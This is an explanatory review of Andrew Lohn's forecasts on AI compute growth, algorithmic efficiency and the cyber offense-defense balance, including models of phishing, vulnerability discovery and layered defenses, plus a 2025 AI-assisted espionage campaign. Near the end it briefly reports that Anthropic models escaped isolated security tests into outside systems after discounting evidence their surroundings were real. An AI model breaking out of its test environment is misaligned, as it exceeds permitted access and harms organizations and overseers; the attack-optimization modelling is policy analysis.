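Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan was one of the experts who gave Lohn and Musser feedback in 2021. The table compares these figures with the trendline, extended at one doubling every 3.4 months.

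| Date | Trendline (operations) | Actual training (operations) | Trendline ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 1.7 × 10^24 | GPT-3: 3 × 10^23 | between 5 and 6 |
| March 2023 | 1.7 × 10^27 | GPT-4: 2 × 10^25 | about 80 |
| December 2023 | 1 × 10^28 | Gemini Ultra: 5 × 10^25 | about 200 |
| June 2026 | 5 × 10^30 | Most 2026 Claude models: under 10^26 | over 50,000 |

The June 2026 figure is for a run that costs as much as GDP, about $26 trillion. At $450 per petaFLOPS-day, that buys 58 billion petaFLOPS-days, or 5 × 10^30 operations. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, which leaves room for larger runs behind Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. But even a run 100 times larger than 10^26 operations would fall short of the trendline by a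 factor of 500.

Lohn and Musser were clearly right that the trend would break, though this was their safest prediction because no one can spend a country's entire output on one model.

Their forecast for GPT-4 was bolder and only partly right. They assumed that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation is about half that, but the size they based the forecast on was much further off. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn put GPT-4 at no more than about 520 billion parameters, roughly a thirtieth of the original assumption.

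The error came from equations OpenAI published in 2020, which favored very large models trained on relatively little text. By the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token, 450,000 petaFLOPS-days would be enough to train a model of 17.5 trillion parameters on about 370 billion tokens, hardly more than GPT-3's 300 billion. Google then showed with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, that developers got better results by training smaller models on more data.

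### The disagreement with Epoch AI

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn argued that growth in compute was slowing. Using Epoch AI's data on models near the record for compute, he found that a line with a bend fitted far better than a straight one. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with the ten largest models at any given time and also found a bend, around 2018. Since then, compute had grown about 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. That estimate excludes two Go-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute, and including them lowers it to 3.3.

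The two analyses differ over what happened next and why. Epoch AI saw no further slowing and recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the best description of recent growth. Lohn suspected that diminishing returns were making companies reluctant to spend more. Epoch AI was unsure of the cause but suggested instead that AI experiments could grow very quickly until about 2018 because they were small compared with the hardware available. Beyond about 10^22 operations, developers needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which take longer to build.

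The timing favors Epoch AI's explanation. At Lohn and Musser's price, 10^22 operations cost about $52,000. The true cost was probably several times higher, but it is unlikely to have deterred Google. Diminishing returns should also have slowed growth further as runs became more expensive, yet the rate held steady through May 2024.

Investment in hardware has also continued. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could still expand by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing capacity of the previous quarter's shipments. More data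 centers do not necessarily mean larger training runs, because companies also need chips to serve users and run experiments.

Lohn also noted that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. If the gaps had kept doubling, GPT-5 would have arrived in 2028, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 by late 2025. However, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He attributed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to later stages of training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This fits Lohn's argument that developers could gain more from using models inventively than from making them larger.

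### Whether algorithms made up the difference

Lohn and Musser doubted that better algorithms could fully compensate for slower growth in compute. Their main evidence was that a model in 2018 could match AlexNet with a twenty-fifth of the operations AlexNet needed in 2012. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, far more slowly than compute grew over the same period.

Newer estimates for general-purpose models are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which would compound to more than 46,000-fold over six years. Multiplying that rate by Epoch AI's figure for compute growth, 4 to 5 times a year, gives combined growth of 24 to 30 times a year, compared with about 20 for the old trendline and the AlexNet rate. If the new figures are right, algorithmic progress has more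 than made up for slower growth in compute.

That condition is uncertain because efficiency is hard to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 2 to 22 months, a range that includes both the AlexNet rate and the sixfold rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, which is close to the AlexNet result. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and they left out the later stages of training and anything that companies keep secret.

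Capabilities have improved faster than compute alone would suggest. The best score on an index that combines many tests has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

Pretraining has also sped up, at least at OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures for the evaluation organization METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

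This does not show that better algorithms were responsible, because more compute also lowers loss. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong discussion, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured loss, though he doubts it.

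Anthropic's account supports Lohn and Musser's emphasis on algorithms more directly. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than just more compute. Researchers still need compute to discover and test those algorithms, so this is not a reason for governments to neglect it. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

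Efficient training makes compute a poorer guide for regulators. Most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish wants rules to also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

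## Whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders

An AI model that reads and writes code well can help people break into computers or protect them. Before ChatGPT existed, Lohn began asking whether attackers or defenders gain more, a question known as the offense-defense balance.

### Phishing, software flaws and patches

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, modeled three parts of the contest mathematically. In phishing, an attacker sends emails that trick employees into opening a way into the network. Each extra email raises the chance that someone clicks, but also the chance that someone or some filter raises the alarm. If each email has a probability c of a click and a probability a of an alert, the chance that N emails lead to an undetected break-in is

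(1 − (1 − c)^N) × (1 − a)^N

With ordinary emails and a 3% click rate, the attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which succeeds 28% of the time. If AI wrote emails as convincing as the best human ones, the click rate would rise to 30%, and the attacker would succeed 84% of the time with nine messages. If filters also improved enough to catch a quarter of the emails, the success rate would fall back to 28%, with two messages. The published table wrongly lists a 1.5% employee reporting rate for the 84% result, which is correct only if employees report 0.5% of the emails. At 1.5%, the attacker's best result is 77%, with eight messages.

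A person could easily write nine emails, so Lohn and Jackson expected little change for organizations that skilled attackers already target. They expected more trouble for organizations that had never been worth an attacker's effort.

The second model covered the search for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into software. The rate of discovery falls over time according to a power law, and a larger exponent means a faster decline. For simple automated testing the exponent is about 3, so the flaws it can find soon run out, and faster testing lets developers fix them before release. For groups of people the exponent is about 0.4, and they never run out of flaws to find. At that exponent, searching ten times as fast finds about four times as many flaws in the same period. Lohn and Jackson concluded that AI that merely searched faster would help defenders, but AI that searched as inventively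 as people might do more harm than good.

Their third model simulated the race between patches and exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. About 80% of vulnerabilities had a patch on the day they became public, while attackers needed about 50 days to produce exploits for half of them. But after 100 days, only about half of all machines had patches installed for half of the vulnerabilities. Installing patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%. They also wrote that it would cut the number of exposed computers on day 100 by "400 percent". A cut of more than 100% is impossible, so they presumably meant a several-fold reduction.

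Writing patches faster would help much less. CSET's one-page version of *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* calculates that if both exploits and patches appeared instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without those advances. Defenders already have most patches early, so attackers gain more from the extra speed.

In 2023 CSET published a report on autonomous cyber defense, meaning systems that protect a network without a person assigning each task. CSET said that work on AI for security had focused on detecting attacks and largely neglected such systems, but that this was about to change.

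### Sixty-six arguments

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, which he wrote after his White House service, Lohn (2025) collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict from a paper by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. Jervis founded the theory of the offense-defense balance in 1978. Lohn then considered how each argument would change at several levels of AI progress, from the status quo to systems that break apparent limits.

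The result was 44 expected effects and no single answer, partly because "balance" can refer to money spent, damage done or the temptation to attack, which may not change together. Even estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn called his assessments preliminary and did not try to judge whether the original arguments were right.

He condensed the results in CSET's *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, published in May 2025. Many of the effects pull in opposite directions:

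- AI will almost certainly create more code and more systems to protect. But a phone or a piece of industrial equipment with its own built-in model may need fewer network connections, which leaves attackers fewer ways in.
- AI may find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. It can also clean up old code, install updates and check that a network follows security standards, all work that defenders have too few people to do.
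- AI speeds up the analysis of software for both sides. Defenders, however, can deliberately slow things down, for example by requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes critical files.
- AI gives unskilled attackers better tools and removes clues to their identity, such as their coding style. Investigators will probably still rely mainly on other evidence, such as intercepted messages and who owns the computers used.

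Lohn expected AI to strengthen defenses overall, provided that defenders, also using AI, could keep up with the discovery of new flaws. His first recommendation was to reward AI developers for reliability rather than originality, because defenders must perform a huge number of simple tasks without mistakes, and a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Attackers need new ideas but can usually tolerate errors. He also wanted funding for software with mathematically proven security and for patches that install without a restart. He advised operators to keep manual controls, and the skill to use them, in case the digital ones fail.

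### How many layers are enough?

Two of the 18 arguments seem to contradict each other. One is that attackers need to succeed only once, and the other is that they must get past every defense. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) worked out how the two combine. Today a computer worm can attack a million times, but every attempt is the same, so a defense that stops one usually stops them all. Lohn considered AI attackers that each try something different.

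Suppose a network has n layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls and intrusion detectors, and each fails against a given attack with probability p. If the layers fail independently, one attack gets through all of them with probability p^n and fails with probability 1 − p^n. If there are N independent attacks, they all fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The chance L of at least one breach is therefore

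L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When L is small, it is close to N × p^n, so a network can withstand about L / p^n attacks. Each new layer multiplies that number by 1/p. If weak layers each fail 43% of the time and the target is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach, ten layers hold against about five attacks. Each extra layer multiplies that number by 2.3, so about 25 layers hold against a million.

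Lohn found a similar pattern when layers only delay an attacker until someone notices. If defenders detect intruders at rate λ and each of n layers takes time τ to break, an attacker gets through unseen with probability e^(−λτn). If AI makes both sides ten times faster, λ rises tenfold, τ falls tenfold and the probability stays the same. Faster attackers can make more attempts, but a few more layers make up for that. Changing the two sides' relative speed matters much more.

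These results assume that attackers learn nothing from failure. At the opposite extreme, every layer stops the first attempt, but the attacker then knows how to beat that layer every time. Breaking through n layers then takes only 2n attempts, or 50 for 25 layers. In that case, layers are useful mainly because each failed attempt is a chance to catch the attacker.

Let d be the chance of detection per attempt and N_A the number of separate attackers. If p is now the chance of breaking a layer on each attempt, n layers cost an attacker roughly n/p attempts on average. The chance of remaining undetected through that many is about (1 − d)^(n/p), or e^(−nd/p). Multiplying by N_A gives the expected number of successful attackers, which is small only if nd/p is larger than the natural logarithm of N_A. Lohn's condition for a workable defense is

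nd/p − ln(N_A) > 1

When the left side is exactly 1, the chance of a breach is still about 30%, so a defender needs a larger margin. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, with p and d both at 5%. The left side is then 15 − 11.5, or 3.5, and his full formula puts the chance of a breach just under 5%. By the same formula, doubling the attackers raises that chance only to about 9%, while doubling the layers instead cuts it to about two in 100 million.

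### Weak points in the calculation

The example is too optimistic because the formula gives every attacker average luck. With p and d both at 5%, an attacker facing one layer breaks it before being caught about 51% of the time. The chance of passing 15 layers is 0.513^15, or about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, which makes a breach almost certain. Getting the chance of any breach below 5% takes 22 layers instead of 15.

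Lohn's main conclusion holds after this correction because each layer still stops about half of the remaining attackers. But better detection helps less than he calculated. With 15 layers, doubling d to 10% would leave about a 1% chance of a breach, while his formula gives roughly one in 100 million.

A more basic problem is that real layers can fail together, as when a stolen administrator's password opens several at once. If one attack in a million bypasses every layer, a million attacks have a 63% chance of at least one breach, however many layers the defender adds. Lohn showed that assuming equally strong layers is cautious, but his result does not cover layers that share a weakness.

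AI may also make attackers harder to notice. If it cut d from 5% to 2.5%, the defender in the corrected example would need 38 layers instead of 22. Lohn acknowledged that layers cost money, slow down work and annoy users. Adding them would be hardest for small organizations, which already cannot afford large security teams, and for the "trailing-edge" organizations discussed in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which are slow to adopt new defenses.

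Some of Lohn's other simplifications favor the attacker. For example, he left out that when defenders catch one intruder and fix the vulnerability, they also shut out everyone else who had found it.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code tool to break into organizations, and it judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* quotes the company's account that the attackers tried about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Nguyen writes in *Scaling Intelligence*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

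Lohn responded in the magazine *The National Interest* that December. In *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned that the deeper danger was the breakdown of defense in depth against attackers who adapt and work at large scale, rather than new hacking tools. He repeated the point to Congress's U.S.-China commission in April 2026. He testified that the attackers had used ordinary techniques, but the AI could try many approaches, and that layering defenses "breaks down" against an opponent that keeps probing and learning.

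This later warning conflicts with the conclusion of his own paper, which he cited in support. In the paper he found that layered defenses have some prospect of holding, even against attackers who learn, and in May 2025 he had called them promising. The paper's equations are compatible with both statements, because layers break down if nobody notices the failed attempts but can hold if detection is good and defenders repair the damage. The warning leaves out the condition that failed attempts go unnoticed, so it is stronger than the paper supports.

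The campaign does not settle the question. Most of the targets apparently kept the attackers out, which is evidence against a general collapse of layered defense. But Anthropic detected the activity on its own service, and attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers would avoid that kind of detection.

### Other assessments of the balance

In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes a clearer position than Lohn on the direction of change. Withers finds that AI has historically helped defenders, who could use it to respond to new threats at scale. But CNAS warns that as models become more autonomous, they could tip the balance toward attackers in "dramatic and potentially dangerous ways".

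Autonomous attackers would greatly increase the number of attacks, but Lohn's equations show that a defender can offset this with a few more layers of defense. So for attackers to gain the advantage, as Withers fears, AI would also have to do at least one of three things, all of them plausible: make attacks stealthier, find weaknesses that several layers share, or advance faster than organizations can add defenses.

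An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about cyber conflict between states. Large organizations have more data to train defensive AI, so automation should help attackers least against the most valuable targets. The author expects AI to calm such conflict, though attackers who find ordinary operations too hard may risk a single dramatic attack. The article's evidence ends in early 2025, before the espionage campaign and the much stronger models of 2026.

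### Testimony on China

Lohn (2026) told the commission on April 30, 2026, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that China had mixed motives for taking American AI. The Chinese government blocks American AI services and, as of a week earlier, had not bought the advanced chips that the US government had recently allowed it to buy. It wants a domestic industry and fears depending on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. Chinese companies try to reach the most users with cheap models that anyone can download, while American companies compete to build the most capable systems.

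Yet Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet had also accused China of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs. Lohn thought the reasons to steal were growing. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release, so a government that wanted to test it would have to steal it. The AI companies also held details of thousands of undisclosed software flaws, which gave attackers another reason to target them.

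Lohn said it was "not clear yet" who benefits from AI in cyber conflict. Attackers were mostly experimenting, and the danger of a large boost to Chinese hacking was "more hypothetical than realized". Defenders were starting to receive more reports of flaws than they could handle, and some software maintainers had closed the programs that pay people for finding bugs as a result. Each published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it on machines without the update. By leading in finding flaws, the United States could therefore end up giving adversaries intrusion tools.

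Lohn proposed giving software makers more than the customary 90 days' notice when someone reports many flaws at once, and having the people who find the flaws do more of the patch testing. He also asked for binding federal security standards for large AI developers. Most broadly, he argued that before Americans provide energy, financing and regulatory relief for AI, Congress should require assurances that developers can protect the technology from theft. He did not specify what would count as adequate protection. Distillation would be especially hard to prevent, since it uses a model's normal outputs and may not be illegal.

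### Later in 2026

Lohn's assessment soon changed. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), he and his CSET colleague Jessica Ji wrote that predictions of AI-powered attacks "seem to be coming true" and that new models matched the best human hackers. They considered limits on access to such models a temporary measure at best, because competitors catch up. Lohn had told the commission that Chinese models tended to trail by about half a year. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable cyber models in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already.

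In 2026, AI broke into real systems without a malicious user when Anthropic's models entered outside organizations' systems during security tests that should have stayed isolated. The company paused some testing, resumed it under new rules, and blamed both the models' misalignment and faulty security (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). Anthropic's September assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These incidents show offensive ability beyond the experiments Lohn had described in April, but they do not show whether AI would beat a prepared defender. Experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) thought that established security controls could largely contain the risk.

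The evidence on patching supports Lohn more directly. Nguyen reports that Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. That looks more like the inventive searching that worried Lohn and Jackson in 2022 than the simple testing they expected to help defenders. Fixing so many flaws is also risky, because patches occasionally crash the computers that install them. Lohn cited Delta's 2024 lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike over a software update that had led to mass flight cancellations. He and Ji still think installing patches safely is harder than finding flaws or writing patches, especially for infrastructure that must run continuously.

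### Estimating the risk of catastrophe

There are some statistics on past break-ins but none on an AI catastrophe, and policymakers often ask experts to guess its probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes also asking how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. For example, suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you have not seen. Lohn's measure of Belief counts only the evidence for rolling a star, which gives 1/6. Plausibility is whatever the evidence does not rule out, or 4/6, and the gap between the two is ignorance. A probability estimate from the visible sides alone would be 1/3. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could hold the same Belief, 0.05%,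 and differ only over the evidence against catastrophe and how much they do not know. The method still depends on expert judgment, and he concedes that different rules for combining opinions can give very different answers. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32% if they regard everything else as unknown, but about 4% under one common rule if they count the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against catastrophe.
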